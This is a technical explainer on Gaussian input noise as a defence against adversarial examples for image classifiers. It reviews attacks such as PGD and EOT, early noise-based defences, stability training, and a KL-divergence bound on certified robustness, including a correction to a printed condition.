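# Gaussian input noise as a defence against adversarial examples, and its Kullback-Leibler analysis

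## Adversarial examples, Gaussian noise and the divergence between distributions

Gaussian input noise is a defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets them wrong. To protect an image classifier, the defender draws a random number from a normal (Gaussian) distribution for each pixel value, adds it, and passes the noisy image to the classifier. Researchers have tried this since 2014, but the theory came later. Noise turns a single image into a probability distribution over images, and a small change to the image moves that distribution only a little. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, quantifies this shift. Zhang and Liang (2019) used it in *Defending against Whitebox Adversarial Attacks via Randomized Discretization* to prove a lower limit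 on accuracy that holds against every attack up to a stated size.

### Adversarial examples and their size

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They used numerical optimization to search for the smallest change to a correctly classified image that would make a network give it a chosen wrong label. They found such a change for every network and every image they tried, and it was usually too faint to see.

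They also compared these changes with random ones. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, adversarial changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to 0%. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times larger, made the digits hardly readable to a person, but accuracy was still 51%.

The direction of a change matters far more than its size. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave a simple explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Take a unit that computes a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average magnitude m. An attacker who moves every input by ε, each in the direction of its weight's sign, shifts the sum by εmn. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, so the shift they cause grows only with the square root of n. With many thousands of pixels, the adversarial shift is much larger.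 This difference makes a noise defence possible, because a classifier can tolerate much more random noise than adversarial change. Networks are still vulnerable to adversarial changes, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) treats this as a property of most networks of the kind used for images.

An attacker who could change an image without limit could replace it with a different one, so every evaluation sets a perturbation budget, written ε. The budget is usually measured in one of two norms. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The l2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. If an image has d pixel values and each changes by at most ε, the squared changes add up to at most dε², so an l-infinity budget of ε limits the l2 norm to at most ε√d.

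For MNIST, d is 784 and √d is 28, so an l-infinity budget of 0.1 allows an l2 length of up to 2.8. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, d is 150,528, and the common budget of 8/255 (about 0.031) allows a length of up to about 12.2. An l2 budget of 2.8 on MNIST also allows changes that the l-infinity budget does not, such as turning seven pixels from black to white. A guarantee for the whole l2 budget therefore covers many attacks that an l-infinity attacker could not make.

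Neither norm describes real attackers very well. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call this restriction on the attacker highly limited, but defend it by arguing that a model that fails against small-norm changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones too.

### What the attacker knows and does

A white-box attacker knows the model and the defence completely. If the defence is random, the usual assumption, given by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, is that the attacker knows the distribution of the noise but not the particular draw. Carlini and colleagues consider it fair to keep the draw secret because the defender makes a new one for every input. A single random vector, chosen once and added to every output, would not be a fair secret, because an attacker could work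 it out by comparing the outputs with the expected ones.

In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017), a grey-box attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters but is unaware of the defence. Results against this attacker make a defence look stronger than it is, because the attacks are designed for the undefended model. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying such an attacker, and call for adaptive attacks, which the evaluator designs against the specific defence being tested.

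The standard white-box method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It repeats one update:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + η · sign(∇L(xₜ)) )

L is the loss, which grows as the classifier puts less probability on the correct label, and ∇L is its gradient, which shows how the loss responds to each pixel. The attacker moves every pixel by a small step η in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then returns any pixel that has changed by more than ε to within ε of its original value. A single step with η equal to ε is the older fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues.

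In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) argued for PGD as the standard attack. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they acknowledged that isolated points with much higher loss might exist. Accuracy under PGD is thus an upper limit on a model's true robustness, and is sometimes well above it.

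A random classifier upsets the update, because the gradient changes with every draw of the noise. A step that raises the loss for one draw may lower it for the next. The remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. The attacker maximizes the average loss over the defence's randomness. Since the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, it is enough to draw m samples of noise, w₁ to wₘ, and average before each step:

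xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + η · sign( (1/m) · Σⱼ ∇L(xₜ + wⱼ) ) )

In the 2017 experiments, the researchers took 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, and built adversarial versions meant to survive random rescaling, rotation, shifting, brightness changes and Gaussian noise, all applied together. On average, the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label to 96.4% of the randomly transformed copies. Randomness alone is therefore no protection, and in 2018 Athalye and colleagues used EOT to break published random defences. Randomness does make the attack harder, because each step needs m gradients instead of one, and a wider range of transformations generally required a larger perturbation.

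### Two points and two clouds

Noise can force the attacker to use more of the perturbation budget, and the reason is easiest to see in one dimension. Suppose the classifier receives a single number whose clean value is 0, and the attacker can move it to 0.5.

Without noise, a rule can always separate two distinct points, however close they are. A classifier with a threshold at 0.25 always gives different labels to 0 and 0.5. If a network's threshold were at 0.0001, changing the input from 0 to 0.0002 would change its label.

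Adding a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 to each reading scatters the clean readings around 0 and the attacked readings around 0.5. The two distributions overlap so much that a reading of 0.3 could easily have come from either. The threshold at 0.25 now gives the first label to 59.9% of clean readings and 40.1% of attacked ones. The attack, which always changed the label without noise, now shifts the label's probability by 19.7 percentage points. No other rule separates the distributions better, because their density curves cross at 0.25, so the attack cannot cause a larger shift in any classifier, whatever its threshold.

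There is a price, and the same numbers show it. With no attacker present, the classifier now mislabels four clean readings in ten.

### Measuring the overlap

The value 0.197 is the total variation distance between the two clouds, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. It matters to a defender because it limits how much an attack can change the probability that the classifier returns the correct label. Total variation runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) shows that the area under both curves is 1 minus the total variation, so the clouds here share about 80% of their mass.

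*On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (Pinot, Meunier and colleagues, 2021) derives the exact total variation distance between two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ and means a distance Δ apart. It is 2Φ(Δ/2σ) − 1, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below z. Total variation has no known closed form in general, even for Gaussians, according to *The total variation distance between high-dimensional Gaussians with the same mean* (2018).

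KL divergence is often easier to calculate, and that is its main use here. For distributions P and Q with densities p and q, it is

KL(P‖Q) = ∫ p(z) · log( p(z) / q(z) ) dz

The Kullback-Leibler divergence of P from Q is the average, over values drawn from P, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each value is under P than under Q. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the distributions are equal and has no upper limit. For two distinct points without noise, it is infinite.

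In the example, the log-ratio at a reading z is 0.125 − 0.5z. Clean readings average 0, so the second term also averages 0 and the KL divergence is 0.125. The general formula for normal distributions of equal width is Δ²/2σ². Swapping P and Q can change a KL divergence, but it doesn't for these two distributions.

A divergence in nats does not yet limit any probability. Pinsker's inequality does the conversion:

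TV(P,Q) ≤ √( KL(P‖Q) / 2 )

For a KL divergence of 0.125 it gives 0.25, against the true 0.197. (The name is partly a misattribution, as Berend, Harremoës and Kontorovich (2012) note in *Minimum KL-divergence on complements of L₁ balls*: Csiszár and Kullback obtained the explicit form in 1967.) The inequality runs one way only. Berend and colleagues point out that no general bound exists in the opposite direction, so a large KL divergence does not prove that two distributions are easy to tell apart. Normal distributions with unit variance show how the bound behaves as the means separate:

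| Distance between means | KL divergence (nats) | Pinsker's limit on total variation | True total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.197 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.383 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.683 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0.866 |

For small distances, Pinsker's upper bound on total variation is about a quarter too high, which is tolerable. Once the KL divergence reaches 2, the bound is at least 1 and carries no information, because total variation can never exceed 1. Yet at a divergence of 2 the two Gaussian distributions still share almost a third of their mass, so the noise still has an effect that the inequality can't show.

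The chain rule extends the calculation to all the pixels in an image. It states that the KL divergence between two joint distributions equals the divergence for one part plus the average divergence for the remainder given that part. When the noise on each pixel is independent, the pixels' divergences add up. Sixteen pixels, each moved by 0.5 under unit noise, give 16 × 0.125 = 2 nats. At that divergence, Pinsker's inequality is uninformative because its upper bound on the total variation distance is 1, the largest value that distance can take. Small changes add up here much as they do in the weighted sum of Goodfellow and colleagues.

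The last tool is the data processing inequality. Passing two distributions through the same operation never increases the divergence between them, so we can ignore what happens inside the classifier. The inequality holds for both total variation and KL divergence, and Pinot and colleagues state it as "post-processing cannot increase information".

Zhang and Liang derive the KL version from the chain rule. The joint divergence of the operation's input and output equals the divergence of the inputs plus that of the outputs given the inputs. The second term is zero because the operation is the same in both cases. The divergence of the outputs alone cannot exceed the joint divergence, so it cannot exceed the divergence of the inputs. A network with millions of parameters is one such operation, and the proof does not depend on the values of those parameters.

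### Noisy inputs and predictions

Discussions of noise defences often confuse two KL divergences. The input divergence is between the distributions of images produced by adding noise to the clean image and to the adversarial image. The prediction divergence is between the distributions of labels that the classifier gives to those two sets of noisy images. By the data processing inequality, the prediction divergence is at most the input divergence.

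The prediction divergence can be much smaller than the input divergence. In the one-dimensional example, the input divergence is 0.125 for every classifier. The prediction divergence is about 0.079 with the threshold at 0.25, and about 0.003 with the threshold at 3, where few readings of either kind fall. It is zero for a classifier that always returns the same label.

The input divergence depends only on the perturbation and the noise, so training does not change it. Training can lower the prediction divergence, sometimes by a lot, but a low value measured on a batch of PGD examples does not rule out a much larger value for another perturbation within the same budget. An upper bound on the input divergence, calculated from the budget alone, holds for every permitted perturbation, but it is loose because it must also hold for the worst possible classifier.

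A small divergence of either kind means that predictions are stable, not that they are correct. Pinot and colleagues give the example of a classifier that picks labels uniformly at random, which is very robust but no more accurate than chance. Stability protects a correct label only if the classifier, under noise, favours that label by a larger margin than the attack can remove.

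## The first defences that added Gaussian noise, at test time and in training

A year after Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples, Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, tried to undo them with random noise. They assumed at first that the misclassified regions of image space, which they called "blind-spots", were small pockets, so adding random noise to an adversarial image should move it out of the pocket.

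### Noise on an unchanged network

Gu and Rigazio trained four networks on MNIST and built adversarial examples that fooled each network at least 99.6% of the time. The average distortion (root-mean-square change per pixel) was between 0.084 and 0.098. Their printed formula omits the square root, but without it, these values would imply perturbations almost as large in the l2 norm as the digit images. They added Gaussian noise either to the input alone or to the input and every hidden layer, ran each image through the network 20 times and averaged the predictions.

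The best result came from a convolutional network, which scans the image with small filters. Adding noise of 0.1 at the input and hidden layers corrected more than 35% of its adversarial examples and lowered its accuracy on clean images by roughly three percentage points.

The noise produced this recovery because this network tended to assign the right label to points near those images. Overlap between the clean and adversarial distributions cannot explain it. A distortion of 0.095 on each of 784 pixels, with a noise level of 0.1, gives an input divergence of about 350 nats, so the two distributions barely overlap and another classifier could have told them apart almost perfectly.

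Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, worked better than noise. On the convolutional network, a blur 11 pixels wide cut the error on adversarial examples from 100% to 43.8% but raised the error on clean examples from 0.9% to 4.0%. The same blur raised the clean error of the other three networks from about 2% to between 11% and 17%.

Noise left most adversarial examples misclassified, so Gu and Rigazio abandoned the idea that these examples lie in small pockets and inferred that the blind spots are relatively large. They also inferred from the success of blurring that adversarial perturbations consist mostly of fine detail.

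They also tried to remove the perturbations with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. Training it on pairs of adversarial and clean images reduced the classifiers' error on adversarial examples from nearly 100% to between 2.2% and 9.2%, even when the examples came from a different network. A denoising autoencoder trained only to remove Gaussian noise of 0.1, without adversarial examples, reduced the error to between 4.9% and 11.5%.

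Gu and Rigazio then attacked the autoencoder and classifier as a single network. The adversarial examples needed an average distortion of 0.038 to 0.051, about half of what the undefended classifiers had required, so the defence made the classifier easier to fool for an attacker who knew about it. They suggested that the autoencoder added blind spots of its own because it had learned nothing about the classification task, and they reported the same weakness for the denoising version. Their noise results come from attacks on the network without noise, so the 35% is a grey-box figure.

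### Voting near the input

Cao and Gong (2017), in *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification*, sampled much more densely around adversarial examples and came to nearly the opposite view. They took an MNIST image of a zero and used three attacks by Carlini and Wagner to turn it into each of the other nine digits. Around each adversarial example they drew 10,000 random points from a cube, changing each pixel by up to 0.3. For most of the examples, the network labelled a majority of these points as zero. Cao and Gong concluded that adversarial examples sit close to the classification boundary, with the correct region just across it.

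Differences between the attacks probably explain much of the disagreement. Carlini and Wagner's method searches for the smallest change that alters each image's classification, so it stops just past the decision boundary. Gu and Rigazio used one optimizer setting for a whole dataset, chosen so that 99% of the examples succeeded, which would push the easier images well beyond the boundary. How much random noise helps therefore depends on how far past the boundary the attack pushes an image.

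Cao and Gong's defence, region-based classification, leaves the network unchanged but replaces its single prediction with a majority vote over random points in the cube around the input. The noise is uniform, not Gaussian. The defender enlarges the cube step by step and keeps the largest size at which the vote is still as accurate as the plain network on a validation set of clean images. The defence therefore doesn't reduce clean accuracy, at least on images like those in the validation set.

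Carlini and Wagner's targeted attacks, which aim for one chosen wrong label, succeeded every time against the plain network. Against the vote, they succeeded less than 20% of the time on MNIST and less than 7% on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes. But Cao and Gong computed these attacks on the plain network and transferred them, because a vote has no gradient to follow. They also tested pushing each finished adversarial example further from the boundary. Doubling the perturbation in this way raised the success rate on MNIST to 64%.

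Cao and Gong describe their attacker as white-box because it knows the network, the size of the cube and the number of samples. But neither attack optimizes against the vote, which an attacker could do with EOT, so the low success rates are little evidence of how well the defence would resist such an attacker.

Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble*, added a Gaussian noise layer before every convolutional layer, with a noise level of 0.2 before the first and 0.1 before the rest. They used the noise in both training and testing, and averaged the predictions from 50 noisy passes at test time.

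The network had to be trained with the noise. When Liu and colleagues added it only at test time to an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, accuracy fell to about 20% with no attacker present. Gu and Rigazio avoided such a drop on an unchanged network because MNIST digits are simple and their noise was weaker. Training with the noise but leaving it out at test time reduced accuracy under the weaker attacks.

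The adversary was again Carlini and Wagner's attack, this time in an untargeted form that accepts any wrong label, and Liu and colleagues adjusted it to take the randomness into account. It minimizes

c · g(x′) + ‖x′ − x‖²

where x is the clean image, x′ is the changed one, and g is a penalty that shrinks as the classifier moves away from the correct label. A larger weight c makes the attacker care more about success and less about keeping the change small. One of the rival defences in the comparison came from Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat (2017), in *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks*, who add noise during training only and also cap the activations inside the network. The accuracies on CIFAR-10 were:

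| Weight c | No defence | Noise in training only, capped activations | Random self-ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 30.4% | 75.1% | 90.0% |
| 0.03 | 8.9% | 47.9% | 86.1% |
| 0.06 | 5.1% | 30.9% | 79.4% |
| 0.1 | 3.6% | 20.7% | 67.2% |
| 0.2 | 2.2% | 13.5% | 34.8% |

These gains are large, but c does not fix the size of the perturbation, so at the same c the attacker may make larger changes against one network than another. The table therefore does not give robust accuracy in the usual sense. A fairer comparison holds the average l2 distortion at 0.21, where the attack succeeded more than 99% of the time on the undefended network and about 20% of the time on the random self-ensemble. The table also doesn't isolate the effect of test-time noise, because the rival defence trained with a noise level of only 0.05. Adversarial training with PGD, which trains the network on attacks computed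 as it learns, did slightly better than the random self-ensemble but took about ten times as long to train.

Against weaker attacks, averaging 50 noisy passes gave about eight percentage points more accuracy than using one, but a single pass did better once the average distortion exceeded 0.93. Liu and colleagues conjecture that most noisy passes are wrong at that level of distortion, so the average is reliably wrong, while a single pass may still be right by chance.

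The attack on the random self-ensemble accounted for the noise, so these figures are more credible than those for region-based classification, which came from transferred attacks. They still cover only one attack. Stronger attacks later broke several randomised defences, and guarantees for noisy voting also came later.

### Noise in training

A defender can also add noise only during training. Gu and Rigazio tried this on a small scale, training a fully connected MNIST network with noise of 0.1 and then attacking it. The distortion needed to fool the network rose from 0.087 to 0.095 with noise at the input, and to 0.099 with noise at every layer. Error on clean images rose from 1.6% to 1.8% and 2.0%, respectively. The 9% to 14% increase in distortion is modest, but it avoids the main objection to their test-time figures because the attack was on the trained network itself.

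Zantedeschi and colleagues made this the centre of their defence and called it Gaussian data augmentation. Training minimizes the ordinary loss averaged over noisy copies of each image, with the original label attached:

average over w of L₀(x + w, y), with w drawn from N(0, σ²)

They made ten noisy copies of each training image, with a noise level of 0.3 for MNIST and 0.05 for CIFAR-10. They argued that the adversarial training of the time usually protected each image along a single direction and left the attacker all the others, whereas Gaussian noise covers many directions with little computation.

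In a white-box test with the fast gradient sign method, augmentation raised accuracy from 52.1% to 74.0% and increased the smallest perturbation that changed the prediction from 0.202 to 0.440 times the length of the image. The average gradient of the loss on MNIST fell from 0.061 to 0.024, so the network had become smoother around the test images.

The results for attacks transferred from another network are less impressive. On CIFAR-10, augmentation raised accuracy under the fast gradient sign method from 51.6% to 60.0%. Under the three more careful attacks, including Carlini and Wagner's, the augmented network was about a percentage point less accurate than the undefended network (76.6% against 77.8% for Carlini and Wagner's). Zantedeschi and colleagues stress that their method beats the other defences on these tests, and it does beat nearly all of them.

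The year before, Zheng, Song and colleagues (2016) had used noise in training differently, in *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training*. They wanted networks to give the same answer for a photograph and a compressed, resized or cropped copy of it. They had first tried plain augmentation with Gaussian noise, but the network then learned its main task badly. In ranking images by similarity, its score fell from 7,312 without noise to 6,300 with noise of 0.1 and 5,065 with noise of 0.2.

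Their remedy was to apply the ordinary loss L₀ to the clean image only, and to use the noisy copy only to check that the prediction stays put:

L = L₀(x, y) + α · KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + w) )

Here p(x) is the network's probability distribution over labels for the clean image, p(x + w) is the distribution for one noisy copy, and α is the weight on the stability term. Unlike augmentation, which trains the network to label the noisy copy correctly, the stability term only trains it to make the same prediction for the noisy copy as for the clean image, right or wrong. The first term trains the network to predict the correct label.

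Zheng and colleagues' formula for the second term is actually the cross-entropy, −Σ p(x) log p(x + w), which equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of the clean prediction. Minimizing it therefore also rewards confident predictions on clean images. This difference from minimizing the KL divergence disappears only if training treats the clean prediction as fixed.

Unlike the input and prediction divergences, this KL term compares a clean image with a noisy copy of it. The formula does not include an adversarial image, so a small value does not by itself limit what an attacker can do.

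Zheng and colleagues tested stability training on Inception, an image classifier from Google. It left accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs almost unchanged (77.9% against 77.8%) and raised accuracy on heavily compressed ones from 61.1% to 67.9%. They did not test any attack, so their experiments show robustness only to ordinary image damage.

Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff (2019), in *Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training*, compared data augmentation with stability training on 200 ImageNet classes. With Gaussian noise in both training and testing, augmentation did slightly better at the noise level they had identified as realistic, and stability training did better at other levels. Augmentation was also riskier, because badly chosen settings made accuracy on clean images collapse. For distortions such as rotation, where neither version of the image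 is the natural reference, they averaged the KL divergence in both directions, which improved the results.

In their one adversarial test, Laermann and colleagues found that stability training with only Gaussian noise made the network more robust to the fast gradient sign method than ordinary training did. They warn that robustness to this single-step attack is a poor guide to robustness in general.

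A later comparison suggests a similar effect on clean accuracy. Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis (2021), in *Diverse Gaussian Noise Consistency Regularization for Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration*, drew a new noise level for each noisy copy and trained one network with the KL penalty and another with plain augmentation. On CIFAR-100, ordinary training gave 75.8% accuracy on clean images and 30.6% on images with several kinds of digital noise. Augmentation gave 67.8% and 65.5%, and the KL penalty did better than augmentation on both, with 72.8% and 68.4%. The test again used random corruption rather than an attack.

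### What the KL penalty measures

For small noise, a short calculation shows what stability training penalizes. Let pₖ be the probability that the network gives to label k, and let gₖ be the gradient of log pₖ with respect to the pixels. The KL divergence between the predictions at x and x + w is the average, weighted by pₖ, of log pₖ(x) − log pₖ(x + w). Expand each logarithm in powers of w. The first-order terms cancel, because the probabilities always add up to 1 and whatever one label gains the others lose. The second-order terms leave

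KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + w) ) ≈ ½ · Σₖ pₖ (gₖ · w)²

The noise on each pixel is independent with variance σ², so the average of (gₖ · w)² is σ²‖gₖ‖². The average penalty is therefore

(σ²/2) · Σₖ pₖ ‖gₖ‖²

The sum measures how sensitive the predictions are to the pixels at x. It is the trace of the Fisher information matrix, which gives the sensitivity in every direction. Doubling the noise level quadruples the penalty, as long as the noise is small enough for the expansion to hold.

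Liu and colleagues had made a similar expansion for training with noise and the ordinary loss, in which the extra term is σ²/2 times the trace of the loss's second-derivative matrix. For cross-entropy loss and a network that is piecewise linear in its input, as many image classifiers are, this matrix equals the Fisher matrix. So with very small noise, augmentation and stability training with α = 1 penalize the same quantity. They differ at larger noise levels, where augmentation forces the network to classify badly degraded images. Liu and colleagues interpret their term as a limit on how steeply the loss can change, but this assumes that the loss is convex in the input, which is not true of neural networks in general.

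The trace adds up the sensitivity over all directions. Random noise spreads its length across all of them, while an attacker can put the whole perturbation into one. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 pixel values, but a network with ten labels can be sensitive, to this order, in at most nine perpendicular directions, because its matrix is built from ten gradients whose weighted sum is zero. At least one direction must therefore account for a ninth or more of the total sensitivity. By the same approximation, an attacker who moves along that direction by the typical length of the noise causes a divergence at least 341 times the average under noise, and up to 3,072 times if the network is sensitive in only one direction. A network with an average penalty of only 0.001 nats can therefore have a divergence of 0.3 to 3 nats in the worst direction.

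The expansion can also miss a nearby boundary. Suppose there are two labels, the network gives the wrong one a probability of 0.0001, and the log-odds in favour of the right one fall by 20 for each unit of distance in some direction. The boundary is then only 0.46 units away. Sensitivity at the starting point is tiny, since a very confident prediction hardly changes at first, so the expansion predicts a divergence of 0.004 nats at the boundary, where the true value is 0.69.

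Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis point out that the trace is an upper bound on the largest sensitivity in any direction, so reducing it helps somewhat. But the bound is local and, in thousands of dimensions, very loose. Controlling the worst direction requires searching for it. TRADES, an adversarial training method they use for comparison, does this by keeping the KL penalty and replacing the random noise with a perturbation found by PGD.

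### Errors in noise and the nearest adversarial example

Average behaviour under noise still says something about the worst case. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, worked out how much, starting with a linear classifier, whose boundary is a flat plane. Let the clean image lie at l2 distance D from the plane. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the plane can carry the image across, and that part is a single normal draw with standard deviation σ, however many pixels there are. The error rate in noise is therefore μ = Φ(−D/σ), which gives

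D = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

If the decision boundary is flat, an error rate of 1% at a noise level of 0.1 puts the nearest error at a distance of about 0.23. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise at that level has a typical length of 0.1 × √3072, or about 5.54, so the nearest adversarial example is more than twenty times closer than a typical noisy image. A flat boundary is therefore enough to reproduce the gap that Szegedy and colleagues found between random and adversarial changes.

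The formula assumes a flat decision boundary, which real networks do not have, so Ford and colleagues tested it on images from the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets. For each image, they found the noise level at which a network's error rate was 1% and compared it with the distance to the nearest error that PGD could find. Most images lay close to the line that the formula predicts, both for ordinary networks and for networks trained on Gaussian noise. A network trained adversarially by Mądry and colleagues deviated most from the line, and its nearest errors were further away than the formula predicts from its accuracy in noise.

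The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality also implies that, for any classifier with error rate μ below one half in the noise around an image, the median distance from a *noisy* copy to the nearest error is at most −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ). A flat boundary reaches this limit, so no other shape can give a larger median distance. In the example above, at least half of the noisy copies lie within about 0.23 of an error.

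The theorem covers an attacker who sees the noisy image and then changes it. When a test-time defence adds fresh noise, the attacker has to choose the perturbation before the noise is drawn, so the theorem does not establish how well such a defence works. For clean images, the link between noise and adversarial examples is still only an empirical finding about the networks tested.

The exception among them was an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist small l-infinity changes. It was less accurate in noise than an ordinary network, with 78.2% accuracy against 96.9% at a noise level of 0.3. It appears to have learned to threshold its input, turning greys into black or white, which removes small changes to each pixel but not larger ones.

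Ford and colleagues nonetheless propose accuracy on images with Gaussian noise as a quick check on new defences. They tested several published ImageNet defences that Athalye and colleagues had shown to work only by obscuring the attacker's gradients, and none improved accuracy on noisy images. Training on noise improved robustness to PGD, though less than adversarial training did. It also reduced accuracy on low-contrast images. At the most severe contrast reduction in a CIFAR-10 benchmark, the ordinary network was 85.7% accurate, while one trained with noise of up to 0.1 was 19.4% accurate.

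By the same formula, a network with a flat boundary would need an error rate below 10⁻¹⁵ at a noise level of 0.6 to keep every error at least 5 units away from an ImageNet photograph. The network that Ford and colleagues trained for that noise level mislabelled 40.3% of the noisy test images.

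## How Gaussian noise bounds the KL divergence, and what the bound guarantees

Zhang and Liang prove a limit on what an attacker can do to any classifier, provided that the defender adds fresh noise to every input. Their proof starts from the noise and assumes nothing about the decision boundary, whereas Ford and colleagues had to assume a flat boundary to get from errors in noise to the nearest adversarial example. The defence Zhang and Liang recommend also discretizes the noisy pixels, but the proof is easiest to follow for plain Gaussian noise on an unchanged classifier, which they call Gaussian randomization.

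### The divergence between two noisy images

Let x be a clean image with d pixel values and x′ the attacker's version of it. With noise of level σ, each pixel that the attacker moves by Δ adds Δ²/2σ² to the input divergence. For the whole image,

KL = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² / 2σ² = ‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²

Here ‖x − x′‖ is the l2 length of the perturbation. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) gives additivity over independent parts as an equality, so the formula is exact. For a given σ, the divergence depends only on the perturbation's length, not on the image or which pixels change. A perturbation of length σ always produces a divergence of 0.5 nats, and one of length 2σ produces 2 nats.

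Under an l-infinity budget of ε, no squared change exceeds ε², so

KL ≤ dε² / 2σ²

An attacker who moves every pixel by the full ε reaches this limit.

### From divergence to margin

The classifier now labels the noisy images. By the data processing inequality, the divergence between the two label distributions is at most ‖x − x′‖²/2σ² for any classifier. More specifically, the defender wants to know whether the correct label is still the most probable.

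Zhang and Liang measure this by the margin, which is the probability of the correct label y under noise minus that of the likeliest wrong label:

M(x) = P( f(x + w) = y ) − max over z ≠ y of P( f(x + w) = z )

The margin is positive when the correct label is the likeliest. An attack can reduce it by taking probability from the correct label and by giving probability to a wrong one. Neither change can exceed the total variation distance (TV) between the two label distributions, so the margin falls by at most twice that distance. Pinsker's inequality then gives

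M(x) − M(x′) ≤ 2 · TV ≤ √(2 · KL)

For Gaussian noise, the square root cancels the square in the KL formula, leaving

M(x′) ≥ M(x) − ‖x − x′‖ / σ

The correct label therefore remains the likeliest whenever

‖x − x′‖ < σ · M(x)

Zhang and Liang state the condition as a KL divergence below M²/2 nats. For plain Gaussian noise, this is equivalent to the condition on the perturbation's length, which is easier to use.

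Suppose the noise level is 0.15 and a network labels 85% of the noisy copies of a handwritten seven correctly and gives 10% the most common wrong label. The margin between the two labels is 0.75, so a perturbation shorter than 0.1125 cannot change the most common label. An attack of length 0.06 gives a KL divergence of 0.08 nats and reduces the margin by at most 0.4, leaving at least 0.35.

A margin cannot exceed 1, so this argument never certifies a perturbation of length σ or more. At length σ, the KL divergence is 0.5 nats, a quarter of the value at which Pinsker's inequality becomes uninformative. Practical classifiers cannot reach even this limit, because a margin of 1 requires giving one label with probability 1 under the noise. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) observe in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that Gaussian noise can land anywhere in image space,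 so only a classifier that gives the same label almost everywhere can meet this requirement.

### How many votes the defender needs

A single noisy prediction can be unreliable even when the margin is positive. With ten labels, the correct one can have a margin of 0.1 and a probability of only 19%. Even if a defender runs the network only once, though, an attack can lower the probability of the correct label by at most ‖x − x′‖/2σ. In the example of the seven, an attack of length 0.06 cannot reduce it from 85% to below 65%.

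The defender can do better by classifying many noisy copies and returning the most frequent label. This approximates the smoothed classifier, which returns the most likely label under noise and would require unlimited copies to compute this way. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of error when only m copies are used. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2025) gives the inequality for the sum of m independent random variables, each confined to a range of width r. The chance that the sum falls short of its expected value by t or more is at most exp(−2t²/(mr²)).

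Take one wrong label z. Score each vote +1 if it goes to the correct label, −1 if it goes to z and 0 otherwise. If γ is the margin left after the attack, the average score is at least γ, so the expected total is at least mγ. For z to tie or win, the total would have to fall short of its expectation by at least mγ. The range has width 2, so the chance of this is at most exp(−mγ²/2). Adding up the chances for all the wrong labels, with k labels in total, gives

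P(wrong result) ≤ (k − 1) · exp(−mγ²/2)

To keep this below a chosen failure rate β, the defender needs

m ≥ (2/γ²) · ln( (k − 1)/β )

For a failure rate of one in a thousand, the numbers of votes are:

| Margin left after the attack | Votes with 10 labels | Votes with 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73 | 111 |
| 0.35 | 149 | 226 |
| 0.1 | 1,821 | 2,763 |
| 0.01 | 182,100 | 276,291 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of votes needed. The number of labels hardly affects this number, and the number of pixels doesn't enter the formula. Each vote is a full pass through the network, so an image close to the limit of the guarantee can take a lot of computation to classify.

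### The condition as printed

Zhang and Liang's formal statement of the result contains a slip. With U for the upper bound on the KL divergence, their condition (11) reads

δ = U − M²/2 > 0

and the conclusion is that the majority label is correct with probability at least 1 − k · exp(−2mδ²). Taken literally, the condition would certify the images for which the argument fails, and a stronger attacker would make more images safe. The sentence just before it in the paper has the inequality the right way round, with the divergence below M²/2. Their certified accuracy on ImageNet also disappears as ε grows, which could not happen with the printed sign. Dong and Mao (2023), in *Adversarial Defenses via Vector Quantization*, restate the theorem with the subtraction reversed, as M²/2 minus the divergence.

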